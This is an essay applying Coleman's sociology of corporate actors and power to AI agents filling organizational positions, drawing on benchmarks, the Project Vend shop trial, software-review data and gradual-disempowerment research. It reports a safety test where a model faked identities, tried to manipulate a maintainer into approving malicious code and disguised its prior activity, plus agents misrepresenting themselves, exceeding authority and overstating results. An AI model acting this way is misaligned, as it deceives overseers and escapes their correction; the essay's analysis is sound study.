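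Coleman thought the objection did not apply to his own use of purpose, because he assumed purpose in individuals in order to explain something larger. Anyone who studies the bank can make the same defense. They can reasonably treat the loan agent as if it aimed to keep defaults low when explaining which small businesses in a town get credit, though this assumption does not explain the agent itself.

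A second possibility, and the one that fits Coleman's scheme best, is that the agent gets its purpose from a principal. Coleman divides the self into an object self, which has interests, and an acting self, which serves them. A hired shop manager works as a second acting self for the owner but also has an object self of his own. An AI agent may be the first occupant of a position to be only an acting self, serving interests that come from the bank and whoever the bank acts for.

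The word "agent" can mislead here because computer scientists use it for almost any system that acts. Coleman reserved it for someone who acts in a principal's interest and called anyone who takes action an "actor". A machine could be a good agent in Coleman's sense without being an elementary actor.

Even when an agent's purpose is borrowed, it may be unclear which principal the purpose came from. The vendor may have trained the system to be cautious about money, while the bank tells it to lend more. Both will then influence its decisions, and a manager who reads only the bank's instructions will not fully understand those decisions.

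A machine given its purpose by someone else may still pursue it by unacceptable means. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) discusses instrumental goals, which nobody programmed but which help a system reach the goal it was given. Its main example comes from the UK's AI Security Institute, which tested Anthropic's model Mythos 5 on cybersecurity tasks. The institute reported that the model invented several false identities, tried to manipulate a software maintainer into approving malicious code, and altered its earlier activity to look harmless when someone challenged it.

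Fourie treats this as anecdotal evidence, and one test cannot show how common such conduct is. But it does show that removing the occupant's private interests, which Coleman blamed for much of the trouble in bureaucracies, would not by itself make the occupant faithful. For example, a loan agent with orders to keep defaults down might start refusing loans to roofers.

Finally, machines might leave the corporate actor with no principle of action at all. Suppose machines fill every position at the bank and at a pension fund that owns all its shares. The fund's members still want their pensions, so human interests remain at the end of the chain, but no person in the chain chooses any of the bank's actions. Coleman's middle step, where individuals respond to their situation, would have no individuals in it. Somebody must still have set up the bank and written the first instructions, so this seems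 better understood as a limit that organizations can approach than as the condition of any bank with a few AI agents in its loan department.

The loan agent can still occupy a position in Coleman's sense, because his definition does not require the occupant to want anything. His explanation of why the organization holds together does require actors who want things, but these can be the people who own the bank, work in its other positions or supply its machines.

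### Group agents and the origin of action

The philosopher Christian List would reject the assumption that only human beings can supply a purpose. On his account, as Fourie describes it, an intentional agent represents how things are and how it would like them to be, and can act on both representations. List holds that firms, courts and states can literally be such agents, because social scientists could not otherwise make sense of what these bodies do. He also holds that agency can be biological, social or electronic. On this view, the bank and its loan agent are alike in kind, since both are goal-directed agents that are not human. Placing the loan agent inside the bank therefore creates no special problem, just as placing a clerk there created none.

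Manuel Velasquez, a philosopher of business ethics, had earlier argued that a corporation's actions originate only in its members, whose intentions the corporation shapes and carries out. He later added that only individual persons have intentions in the full sense, because only they have conscious minds in which beliefs and purposes can exist. People may speak of a company as if it had intentions, but only by analogy or because a rule, often a legal one, requires others to treat it that way.

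The two views disagree about a refusal that no person considered. If the loan agent turns down the roofer's neighbor, List can hold that the bank refused her through the agent, which occupies one of its positions. Velasquez has to find a member in whom the refusal originated, but no member saw her application. He could point to whoever wrote the instructions or decided to buy the system. That is a fair answer when the instructions settled her case, but it is weaker when the agent decided a point they left open, because the people who wrote them formed no intention about it.

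Like List, Coleman treated organizations as actors with interests and resources of their own, and like Velasquez, he explained their actions by the actions of persons. He could do both while a person held every position, because any action of the bank was also something a person had done on its behalf. When a machine holds a position, the bank can do something that no person has done on its behalf.

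List's parallel also has a weakness from Coleman's point of view. A bank has something at stake because it can run out of money and cease to exist, but its loan agent loses nothing if the bank fails. Kuipers argues that competition selects for corporations with a drive to survive, whereas a robot may or may not have one. The loan agent is therefore less like the bank than their shared label suggests, even if both pursue goals.

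Philosophers who tie agency to the organization of living things make a similar distinction. They require that a system distinguish itself from its surroundings, follow norms based on what it needs to continue existing, and actively regulate its interactions with the world. Fourie notes that Xabier Barandiaran and Lola Almendros applied these conditions to large language models, the systems on which most AI agents run, and concluded that current ones are not agents. The bank seems to come closer than its loan agent to meeting the requirement about continued existence, although these philosophers would probably not consider the bank an agent either.

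The bank can still put the machine in the position, because a position requires much less of its occupant than either List or Velasquez requires of an agent. The dispute affects how far back an explanation of the bank's conduct has to go. On both Velasquez's view and Coleman's, it has to reach a person eventually. In the case of the roofer's neighbor, the nearest human decision may have been made two years earlier, when an employee in the credit department wrote a sentence about temporary hardship with no particular applicant in mind.

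## How far machines fill positions in 2026

The bank and its loan agent are invented, and it is hard to tell how close real organizations have come to them, because most of the evidence is about tasks rather than positions. A task is a single piece of work, such as checking an applicant's income. The occupant of a position has many tasks, and also has to notice what needs doing next, work to the same standard every week and handle cases nobody planned for. A machine can therefore be good at tasks without being able to hold a position. Similarly, a firm that tells a survey it uses AI may only have given its staff a better search tool.

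### From tasks to positions

AI systems have improved very quickly at individual tasks. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay by the AI company Anthropic, describes CORE-Bench, a test in which a model must reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. Models succeeded about 20 percent of the time in 2024 and had nearly solved the test fifteen months later.

In its Economic Index report of January 2026, Anthropic also used data on tasks to estimate how much of each occupation its model Claude could do. It weighted the tasks in each occupation by their importance to the job and by how often Claude succeeds at them. By this measure, Claude could do large parts of the work of data entry keyers and database architects, but its success rate fell as tasks got longer. Anthropic produced these figures about its own product, and they leave out whatever a job requires beyond its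 listed tasks.

Some researchers have tried to capture that remainder by building whole companies for agents to work in. *TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024) simulated a software startup with its own code repository, shared files, project tracker and chat system. Another language model played the agents' coworkers, each with a name, a job and a set of responsibilities. The agents attempted 175 tasks in programming, project management, finance, human resources and other areas.

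The best agent in the 2025 version of the results ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and completed 30.3 percent of the tasks. Agents generally did better at programming than at administration and finance, although many people would find the administrative and financial tasks easier. Xu and colleagues suspect that this is because developers have concentrated on coding and can train on plenty of public code, while companies keep their paperwork private.

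Some of the failures are hard to imagine in a new employee. One agent asked a colleague whom it should introduce itself to next, was told to meet Chen Xinyi on the frontend team, and stopped without contacting her. Another could not find the person it needed in the chat system, so it renamed a different user to match. The score is now mostly of historical interest because much stronger models have appeared. Even at the time, Xu and colleagues warned against using it to predict whether machines would take over whole jobs.

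*WorkWorlds* (Hua and Lian, 2026), a newer simulation, comes closer to Coleman's idea of a position. It reconstructs a pharmaceutical company from the records of a real one and includes its "employee seats". A seat determines what its holder can see and change, whoever the holder is. The agents worked in six seats on eight tasks based on real events at the company, such as assessing a product's shelf life. With access to everything a human employee in the seat could see, Claude Opus 5 met 79.5 percent of the experts' criteria, Grok 4.6 65.3 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol 59.7 percent.

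The agents often failed because they did not find the right documents. Some seats came with 775 files, though the experts thought about ten were enough for a given task. When an expert picked out those files, agents read the necessary evidence for 90 percent of the criteria, compared with 73 percent when they had to search. Once they had read the evidence for a criterion, they met it at about the same rate in both cases, more than four-fifths of the time. A test that includes only the relevant files therefore overstates how well an agent would do in the job.

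Eight tasks from one company are a small sample. The scores are also based on individual criteria, not whole documents. Each task had nine criteria on average, so a manager who required all of them to be met would approve less than 79.5 percent of Claude's work.

An occupant also has to do the same task correctly again and again. *Claw-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, gave each model the same tasks three times. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 91.3 percent of the general tasks at least once, but only 75.2 percent all three times. Both figures were higher than those of its predecessor, Opus 4.6, but the gap between them had grown from 10 percentage points to 16.

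The newest models still fail often when the work is harder. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work whose results Snorkel AI publishes, the best agent ran on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and passed 45.9 percent of 122 tasks. Its score, which seems to give credit for partly finished work, was 77.4 percent. On Surge AI's test of whether agents can follow a 100-page company handbook while they work, the leader, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 52.3 percent. Both companies sell services to AI developers, so they have some interest in tests that show room for improvement. Still, the gap between 45.9 and 77.4 suggests that the best agent partly finished many of the tasks it failed. Nearly finished work can save an employee hours if she checks and completes it, but it is a problem in a position that the machine holds alone.

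### A shop run by Claude

*Project Vend*, which Anthropic first reported in June 2025, is the best-documented trial of a machine in a whole position. Anthropic and the AI safety company Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in the lunchroom of Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. They told Claude in its instructions that it was the owner. In Coleman's terms, it was closer to a hired manager, because it had a usage right over the stock but no benefit right to the profits.

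The AI shopkeeper in Anthropic's *Project Vend* managed its shop badly. According to the company's second report on the project (2025), the shop lost money, and employees talked the shopkeeper into selling them tungsten cubes well below cost. It also claimed at one point to be a human in a blue blazer.

For the second phase, Anthropic switched to newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5. It also gave the shopkeeper customer records, a web browser and an inventory list that always showed what each item had cost. The business expanded to New York and London, and weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. According to Anthropic, one of the most effective changes was a procedure that required the shopkeeper to check both the price and the delivery date with its research tools before quoting either. Anthropic concluded that it had rediscovered the value of bureaucracy, which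 is consistent with Coleman's view that much of an organization's effectiveness came from its structure.

The shopkeeper still handled unusual situations and dishonest customers badly. It was ready to agree on a price for onions to be delivered months later, until an employee pointed out that a 1958 law bans onion futures. When someone reported shoplifting, it tried to hire that person as a security guard, though it had no authority to hire anyone, and offered $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage.

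Anthropic's employees stocked the shelves, delivered the goods and got the machine shopkeeper out of bad deals. The machine performed most of a shopkeeper's duties but lacked one of the position's most important rights, because the company never gave it access to a payment system and it had to go through a person for every purchase.

The models in that trial are now more than a year old, and later ones would probably do better. Andon Labs also runs a simulated shop, Vending-Bench, whose second version scores models in dollars. Epoch AI's *DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp* page lists a score of $1,034 for that model, which was released in September 2025, and $16,843 for the best-scoring model. But Anthropic set up the real shop partly because simulations had not prepared it for the variety of things people would try.

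### Developers who no longer write most of the code

The clearest evidence from ordinary firms comes from software. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a mid-sized software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the pull requests each engineer completed per month. A pull request is a proposed code change that a colleague normally reviews before it goes into the product. Ten months later, the average active developer was submitting 44.3 a month, up from 21.2. The company labeled about 90 percent of them as written by AI.

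The doubling includes the effects of everything else that changed at the company in those months. When He and colleagues compared developers only with coworkers in the same month, they estimated that AI had raised output by about 46 percent. The researchers regard the company's results as closer to an upper bound than to an average, because it paid for unlimited use of the tools. Gains were about 12 percent in older code, compared with 44 percent in newer code.

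Machines wrote 90 percent of this company's code, but they did not take over its developers' positions. A developer still submitted each pull request, and the number of developers did not fall. Total pull requests rose 3.1-fold while pull requests per developer roughly doubled, which implies that the number of active developers grew by nearly half. He and colleagues do not draw this inference, and part of the increase may come from managers who had written little code before and now started to contribute.

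### Researchers and their assistants

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development under human supervision, up from under 1 percent in February. Anthropic produced this rating itself, using its own models. The figure measures work rather than positions. A company can let a machine lead a quarter of its research without giving it a quarter of its researchers' jobs, if the researchers still choose the projects and decide what to do with the results.

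In an independent trial reported in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave the central question of each of two unpublished papers to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, which had to do the rest of the research itself. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of credit for using the model, and further credit for experiments. The researchers who wrote the two papers, who had spent months on the same questions, then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

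The agents did all the engineering without human help. They understood the questions and proposed approaches much like those of the human authors. But they tested the approaches on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as real findings. The agents' papers scored two and one out of six, and the authors rejected both. A second run of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software had similar problems.

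How the agents used their time and money is especially relevant to whether they could hold a position. Both stopped with hours to spare and more than half their model credit unspent, though their papers had not met their own standard for success. They had asked other AI systems to review drafts, and the reviews raised many of the objections the human authors later made. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats, and neither fundamentally changed its approach after the first ten hours. A research assistant who worked this way would need a supervisor willing to tell her to start again.

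The trial was small. The graders knew that a machine had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. Stronger models have appeared since. But the result fits the pattern in the simulated companies, where agents do well once someone else has decided what the work is and what counts as finishing it.

### Machines as supervisors

In the second phase of its shop, Anthropic put the shopkeeper under a chief executive, another Claude agent called Seymour Cash. Cash set sales targets, received reports and ruled on requests for discounts. Discounts fell by about 80 percent, but Cash approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled store credits, which cost the shop more than discounts would have. The two agents sometimes spent the night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence".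 Anthropic suspected that the shop had made money despite Cash's management.

The company's explanation was that both agents ran on the same model and so had many of the same weaknesses. In Coleman's account, supervision deals with a subordinate whose interests differ from the organization's. Cash and the shopkeeper had no private interests that anyone could identify, but both were too eager to please customers, and a supervisor with the same fault as its subordinate will approve the same mistakes. A third agent, which designed T-shirts and other merchandise, was more useful, which Anthropic attributed partly to the clear division of work between it and the shopkeeper.

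Machines have gone much further in one narrow supervisory duty, checking other occupants' work. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19 to 84 percent. The remaining human reviews also became less detailed. The share of pull requests on which a human reviewer commented fell from about 39 to 21 percent, and about half received a human approval without a comment.

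People were still reviewing more pull requests than before. For every 100 pull requests at the start, there were about 310 at the end. The number with a human review rose from 89 to about 211, while the number without one rose from 11 to about 99. The company had added reviewers, but much more slowly than it added code. He and colleagues found no increase in the share of changes that developers later had to reverse, though they note that this measure misses many kinds of defect.

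Anthropic seems to have the same bottleneck. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human review has become the slowest part of the company's software work. This gives companies a strong reason to automate the reviewer's position next, even if they would rather keep a person there.

Evidence from more organizations is less clear. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public code repositories at 224 organizations that work on AI. Pull requests with traces of AI use were typically less likely to receive a human review, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. Weighting the results by contributor eliminated the gap, which suggests that a minority of very active contributors account for much of it. Among contributors classed as fleet operators, presumably people who run many agents at once, the review rate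 fell from about 50 percent in early 2024, before such agents were in use, to below 30 percent. Even in early 2024, their work was reviewed less often than other people's.

Checking is only part of supervision. An automated reviewer can object to a developer's code, but it does not assign her work, set her pay or decide whether she keeps her job. None of these trials put a machine in charge of human employees. The shopkeeper came closest when it offered to hire a guard, but it withdrew the offer after an employee said it lacked the authority.

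### How many firms, and what happened to jobs

These cases come from AI companies, software firms and laboratories, which are likely to be ahead of other organizations in using AI. In the Census Bureau's regular survey of American firms, the share using AI rose from 18 to 22 percent over eight months, according to figures that the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok discussed in August 2026. A firm counts as a user whether an agent handles its customers or one employee drafts letters with a chatbot, so these figures are a poor measure of how many positions machines hold.

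*The state of AI in 2026*, published in August by the consulting firm McKinsey, reports that 40 percent of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling their use of AI agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier. But the share reporting any effect of AI on earnings stayed at 37 percent. The figures are self-reported, and managers may call a project an agent because it sounds up to date. If machines had taken over whole positions at many of these firms, wage savings would probably have begun to appear in more of their accounts.

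The employment data are more disputed. In August 2026, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University updated their study of young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI. They found no widespread displacement, but employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in those occupations was 19 percent below that of their peers. One would expect this gap if companies had begun giving beginners' tasks to machines while keeping experienced people to direct and check the work.

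Remote work is a rival explanation. Many of the occupations most exposed to AI can also be done from home, and beginners are harder to train remotely. Employers might therefore have become less willing to hire beginners for these jobs even without AI. One could separate the two explanations by comparing occupations that are equally exposed to AI but differ in how much of the work people do at home. If the gap were just as large in the on-site occupations, that would count against the remote-work explanation.

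Even if AI is the cause, machines have not filled a position for every missing young worker. An insurer that gives its experienced claims handlers better software may create two junior positions next year instead of five. Nobody loses a job, and no machine fills the other three positions, because the insurer never created them. Coleman's distinction between a position and its occupant helps show that employment can fall both when machines fill positions and when organizations create fewer of them.

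### Which positions machines hold

Machines come closest to filling a position where the duties are narrow, the case is already prepared and a mistake is easy to reverse, as in the first check of a software change. They partly fill the positions of shopkeeper, software developer and research engineer, where they do much of the work but a person chooses the work, checks it or holds a right it depends on. People remain most secure in positions that involve deciding what the organization should attempt, answering for its contracts or having authority over other people.

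| Position | What machines do | What persons still do | State in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-line code reviewer | Review most changes at one well-studied company | Review about two-thirds of changes, often without comment | Largely filled there |
| Software developer | Write most of the code at some firms | Choose the work and submit the changes | Partly filled |
| Shopkeeper, in a trial | Set prices, find suppliers and deal with customers | Approve purchases, handle goods and correct bad deals | Partly filled |
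| Research engineer | Build and run experiments | Judge the results and redirect the project | Partly filled |
| Lead researcher | Propose approaches and draft papers | Choose questions and decide when the evidence is good enough | Held by persons |
| Manager of employees | Little in these trials | Hire, assign work and dismiss | Held by persons |

The evidence comes almost entirely from work that people do at a computer, and much of it comes from companies that sell AI. In this work, organizations have given machines duties much faster than rights. A company could grant more rights with very little new technology. Anthropic could have connected its shopkeeper to a payment system at any time during the trial, and the software company could stop requiring a person to submit each pull request. The share of positions that machines hold could therefore rise suddenly, without a comparable improvement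 in what they can do.

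## How Coleman measures power and what machine occupants change

Organizations have so far given machines duties faster than rights, and in Coleman's theory power comes from rights. In *Loss of Power*, Coleman (1973) began with a distinction between usage rights and benefit rights, which he took from Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means. A farmer who owns a field has both rights over it, because he chooses the crop and keeps the harvest. If he exchanges the field for shares in a farming company, he has a benefit right to part of its profits, but the company's managers choose the crop. In their 1932 book *The Modern Corporation and Private Property*, Berle and Means described how the owners of large American companies had lost control of them. By their count, managers who owned little of the stock controlled 44 percent of the 200 largest companies outside finance.

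According to Coleman, natural persons give up usage rights when they invest in or join a corporate actor. They gain benefits in return but lose power. Coleman devoted a section of *Foundations* to this tendency, titled "The Drift of Power toward Actors Having Usage Rights".

An example that is not Coleman's shows how power could shift toward managers without any further transfer. Suppose the farming company has $100 million of land and equipment, earns 10 percent a year, pays out half of its profit and reinvests the rest. After about 14 years, its managers will control twice as much. The shareholders will be richer but will have no more say over the crop than before.

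In his lecture on authority, Coleman remarked that the total amount of control over action is constant and only its distribution changes. He admitted that this idea had only aesthetic appeal until somebody showed that it helped the theory. Machine occupants make the idea harder to apply. When an insurer replaces a claims handler with an AI system, the handler regains the control over her working hours that she had given the insurer. The insurer gains control over the machine's work, which no employee had to transfer. The handler has still lost power, because fewer employers want those hours. A measure of power therefore has to include what resources are worth to others as well as who controls them.

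### The linear system of action

Coleman supplied a measure of power, called the linear system of action, in chapter 25 of *Foundations*. *Punctuated equilibrium in a non-linear system of action* (Timmermans 2008) illustrates the idea with an electricity company that wants to build a power plant. The company needs a license from the water authority and land that belongs to a farmers' organization. The farmers want to build wind turbines, for which they need licenses and a connection to the grid. Each party controls something that another party wants, so they bargain.

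The model describes such a situation with two sets of numbers. Control, *c*ᵢⱼ, is the share of resource *j* that actor *i* holds before any trading. Interest, *x*ⱼᵢ, is the weight of resource *j* in actor *i*'s welfare. The shares of each resource add up to 1 across all actors, and each actor's interests add up to 1 across all resources. The model then calculates the power of each actor, *r*ᵢ, and the value of each resource, *v*ⱼ:

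*r*ᵢ = Σⱼ *c*ᵢⱼ *v*ⱼ

*v*ⱼ = Σᵢ *x*ⱼᵢ *r*ᵢ

The symbol Σ means a sum over all resources in the upper equation and over all actors in the lower one. An actor has power if it controls valuable resources, and a resource has value if powerful actors have a strong interest in it. Power and value therefore depend on each other, so the two equations are solved together, and they have a single solution when total power equals 1.

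The equations assume that each actor trades to maximize its utility, which is the product of its shares of all the resources, each raised to an exponent equal to its interest in that resource. Such an actor spends a fixed fraction of its power on each resource. A person with an interest of 0.2 in her own time keeps an amount of it worth a fifth of her power, and uses the rest of her power to get other things. Timmermans explains that the model also requires many actors and many resources, so that everyone trades at the same prices.

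### A worked example

The following example uses Coleman's equations, but the situation and numbers are not his. Natural persons as a group control all labor, and corporate actors as a group control all goods. Persons place 0.8 of their interest in goods and 0.2 in their own time. Corporate actors place an interest of *a* in labor and the rest in goods, such as buildings and computers.

Since persons control all the labor and nothing else, their power equals the value of labor. That value is 0.2 times the power of persons plus *a* times the power of corporate actors. It follows that 0.8 times the power of persons equals *a* times the power of corporate actors. The two groups' power adds up to 1, so:

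power of persons = *a* / (*a* + 0.8)

If people fill nearly all positions, *a* might be 0.8, and each group has half of the power. If machines take over positions until *a* falls to 0.4, persons' power falls to 0.33, and if *a* falls to 0.1, their power falls to 0.11. At that point, persons still control all of their labor and have not signed away any rights.

| Corporate actors' interest in labor (*a*) | Persons' power if they control no goods | Share of goods they end up with | Persons' power if they control a fifth of the goods |
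|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| 0.4 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |

When persons control no goods of their own, the share of goods they receive in exchange for labor equals *a*. They sell four-fifths of their time in each of the first three rows, but their share in the third row is an eighth of what it was in the first. Real people would probably change their hours, but the model keeps their interests fixed.

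These figures are shares, so a group can lose power while its members become richer. Suppose machines raise the output of goods from 100 units to 1,000 as *a* falls from 0.8 to 0.1. Persons used to get 80 units and now get 100, a quarter more, although their power has fallen from 0.50 to 0.11. In 1973 Coleman also described benefits rising as power fell, but in his version persons gave up usage rights to get the benefits. Here they lose power because corporate actors have less use for what they offer.

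If persons control a fifth of the goods as well as their own labor, their power at *a* = 0.1 is 0.30 instead of 0.11. They also keep almost half of their time, because they need to sell less of it. To bring their power back to 0.50, they would need to control about 41 percent of the goods.

### A dividend that the payer can stop

The figure of 0.30 is correct only if persons control their fifth of the goods. If corporate actors hand over a fifth every year but can stop at any time, they still control those goods until they pay them out. A person who lives on such a payment may be comfortable, but she has nothing to withhold if the payer treats her badly, and in the model her power comes only from her labor.

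Alaska has had a dispute of this kind. The state has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half the money, cutting each person's payment from roughly $2,050 to $1,022. The state's supreme court ruled the following year that the dividend had to go through the annual budget like other spending. Residents had a benefit right that depended on other people's usage rights. They also had votes, and in 2018 they elected a governor who had promised full dividends, but the legislature mostly did not approve them.

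Company shareholders have somewhat better protection. They can sell their shares, and courts can overrule directors on their behalf, though they rarely do. In 1919 the Michigan Supreme Court ordered the Ford Motor Company to pay $19.3 million in dividends, money that Henry Ford wanted to spend on expansion. It seems reasonable to count a dividend as control to the extent that the recipient can enforce it. If persons could enforce only half of their claim to a fifth of the goods, their power at *a* = 0.1 would be 0.21.

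Voting rights are harder to count because people have to use them together. Coleman (1968), in *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act*, developed a separate measure for them, the share of all possible combinations of votes that allow a body to act. He concluded that the rules of the United Nations Security Council had nearly immobilized it from the beginning and that enlarging it made this worse. If every member votes yes or no, the Council's rules let 57 of 2,048 combinations pass with the original eleven members, or 2.8 percent. With fifteen members, the figure is 848 of 32,768, or 2.6 percent. People could likewise own shares with a great many votes and still be unable to change a dividend policy if the company's rules required very wide agreement.

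### What the model omits

The example treats all natural persons as one group, which hides how unequal their power may be. The richest tenth of American households own roughly nine-tenths of the stock that households hold. Suppose persons' fifth of the goods is divided just as unequally, and labor is spread evenly. At *a* = 0.1, persons' total power of 0.30 then splits into 0.17 for the richest tenth and 0.13 for everyone else together. On average, a person in the richest tenth has about eleven times as much power as one of the others.

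The model also omits force and law. In the example, persons can affect corporate actors only by trading with them, whereas real citizens can elect a government that taxes companies or limits what they may automate. The model could include legislation as a third resource, and persons would have more power if they controlled it. But someone would have to guess how much of it voters control and how much lobbying companies control, and the calculated distribution of power would depend heavily on that guess.

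Coleman knew his basic equations were too simple. Later chapters of *Foundations* introduce mistrust, losses in exchange, actions that affect third parties, and decisions that cannot be divided into shares. Some of these seem likely to reduce persons' power further. For example, if a job applicant cannot prove that she is reliable, her labor may be worth less to an employer than a machine's work, even if the two are equally good.

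### Which organization gains

In the two-group example, corporate actors gain all the power that persons lose. But an insurer that rents its machines may gain much less than the company that supplies them.

A machine without interests cannot be an actor in Coleman's model, because an actor's interests have to add up to 1. It can only be a resource, and the power that comes from its work belongs to whoever controls it. Timmermans reports that Coleman expected a system to reach a new equilibrium when new actors, new resources or both entered it. An AI vendor is a new actor that controls a new resource, machine work.

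In another example that is not Coleman's, suppose one vendor controls all machine work. The corporate actors that use the machines place 0.1 of their interest in human labor, 0.7 in machine work and 0.2 in goods. The vendor places 0.1 in human labor, 0.1 in machine work and 0.8 in goods. Persons have the same interests as before and control no goods.

| Arrangement | Persons | Corporate actors using the machines | Vendor |
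|---|---|---|---|
| People fill most positions | 0.50 | 0.50 | None |
| Corporate actors own their machines | 0.11 | 0.89 | None |
| They rent machines at high cost | 0.11 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| They rent machines at low cost | 0.11 | 0.80 | 0.09 |

When machines are expensive, the corporate actors that automated have exactly as much power as when people filled their positions, and the vendor has all the power that persons lost. The last row assumes that competition among vendors makes machine work so cheap that its users need to place only 0.1 of their interest in it and can place 0.8 in goods. The users then keep most of the gain.

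Persons have a power of 0.11 in every case with machines, because all the other parties place 0.1 of their interest in labor. How much power persons lose depends on how much anyone still needs their work, and the market for machines determines who gains that power. A law that only weakened AI vendors could therefore help insurers and banks without returning any power to natural persons.

The example also assumes that one party controls each machine's work, but the insurer and vendor usually share that control. The insurer sets the payment limit and decides which files the machine may open. The vendor trains the system, and a single update can change how it treats claims at many insurers at once. Shariff (2026), in *The Authority Resolution Framework*, argues that power struggles continue in organizations that use AI agents, but the main leverage moves to whoever controls an agent's objectives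 and permissions. Shariff proposes a way to audit who has that control, but has not yet tested the framework on a real company.

By Shariff's criterion, the insurer lacks a kind of control over its claims department that it had with human handlers. It could not see into the handlers' minds either, but no outside company could alter all of them at once. The insurer can protect itself by testing each vendor update on old claims before accepting it. If it accepts updates automatically, it has given the vendor part of a usage right, perhaps without noticing.

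### The people who command organizations

Sociologists who study power elites would object that some people always command an organization and wield its power. On this view, the power the claims handler loses goes to the insurer's executives and large shareholders. Who Rules America, a website by the sociologist G. William Domhoff, defines a power structure as a network of organizations and roles, and a power elite as the people who fill those roles. In *The Power Elite* (1956), C. Wright Mills described an interlocking group of corporate, political and military leaders at the top of American institutions.

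Mills and Coleman agreed more than this objection suggests, since both located power in large organizations and thought that people held it through positions. They disagreed about how much the occupant matters. Coleman would emphasize that a dismissed chief executive loses his authority over the company the same day, and that his successor receives it. Elite researchers would reply that the dismissed executive probably sits on two other boards, and that his successor probably comes from the same small circle.

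In November 2023, the board of the AI company OpenAI dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and he immediately lost the rights of his position, as Coleman would predict. More than 700 of about 770 employees then threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days. His personal standing mattered a great deal, which favors Mills, but it mattered because the people in the other positions could quit. If machines had filled most of those positions, the board would have faced far less pressure, unless the machines' supplier had taken Altman's side.

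Machine occupants are therefore likely to strengthen whoever holds the formal rights at the top. Domhoff notes that leaders can already shape lower-level jobs to limit employees' information and flexibility. With machines, they can write those limits into the instructions, and they no longer need to persuade hundreds of people who might refuse. An executive still answers to the board and may depend on a vendor, but he depends less on his staff.

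*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes how this could extend to politics, with the owners of AI turning concentrated economic power into political power and using it to shape later decisions about resources and technology. Companies run by AI systems might seem to leave the owners out. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a legal form for such companies, responds that the returns from automating labor will flow somewhere in any case, and that a human owner will not want the company's assets to serve an AI system's private goals. This is a good reason to expect owners to resist, but their resistance would protect their own interests, not those of the people whose labor the company no longer needs.

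The methods of elite research may need to change, too. Domhoff lists three signs of power: who holds important positions, who has a reputation for power, and who wins when decisions are made. A study of Dallas found that all three pointed to the same people. At a bank with AI loan agents, they could point to different people. The head of lending would have the position and the reputation, while a vendor's training choices determined which applicants got loans. In 1958, the political scientist Robert Dahl criticized Mills for not examining specific decisions. That criticism would be stronger against a study of this bank that looked only at its directors.

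Elite research is a useful correction to Coleman because it explains who benefits when a corporate actor gains power. It does not refute him, since the elite's members still need organizations to exercise that power. Mills thought the elite made whatever decisions of national importance anyone made, but he did not think they controlled history.

### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, a study of AI risk, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) reach a conclusion similar to Coleman's. They argue that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state through a series of small improvements in AI, without a sudden takeover by machines. In the conference version, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, they distinguish explicit controls, such as voting and consumer choice, from a less visible protection, which is that social systems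 have often served human preferences because they needed human participation to function.

That protection corresponds closely to *a* in the worked example. An employer that needs workers has to offer them something, whatever it thinks of them. Kulveit and colleagues cover more than the example does, since culture is hard to describe as a resource that people trade. They also go beyond *Loss of Power*, because Coleman's persons could in principle take back the usage rights they had given up, by leaving or by protesting from inside. A person whose participation nobody needs can still leave, but leaving puts little pressure on anyone.

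*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) applies the argument to governments by comparing them with oil states. A government that depends on its citizens' taxes has a reason to keep them productive, but one that depends on oil, or on taxes from AI companies, has less reason to care about them. The paper names Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, and claims that most citizens of such states live in abject poverty. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments have long given citizens free health care, subsidized fuel and many public jobs. These two countries are better examples of benefit rights without usage rights, because their citizens receive many benefits but have little say in government. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one, so a state's source of revenue does not by itself determine how much say its citizens have.

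People may also lose influence while keeping their positions. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) argues that human workers will probably compete with teams of people and AI assistants before they compete with autonomous agents. If such teams are more efficient but produce work that reflects human values less well, that work could spread through the economy while the people in the teams keep their jobs. The worked example would not show this change, because it counts a worker's labor as under her control when she sells it. A loan officer who approves whatever her software recommends still sells her labor, but she contributes less of her judgment to the decision.

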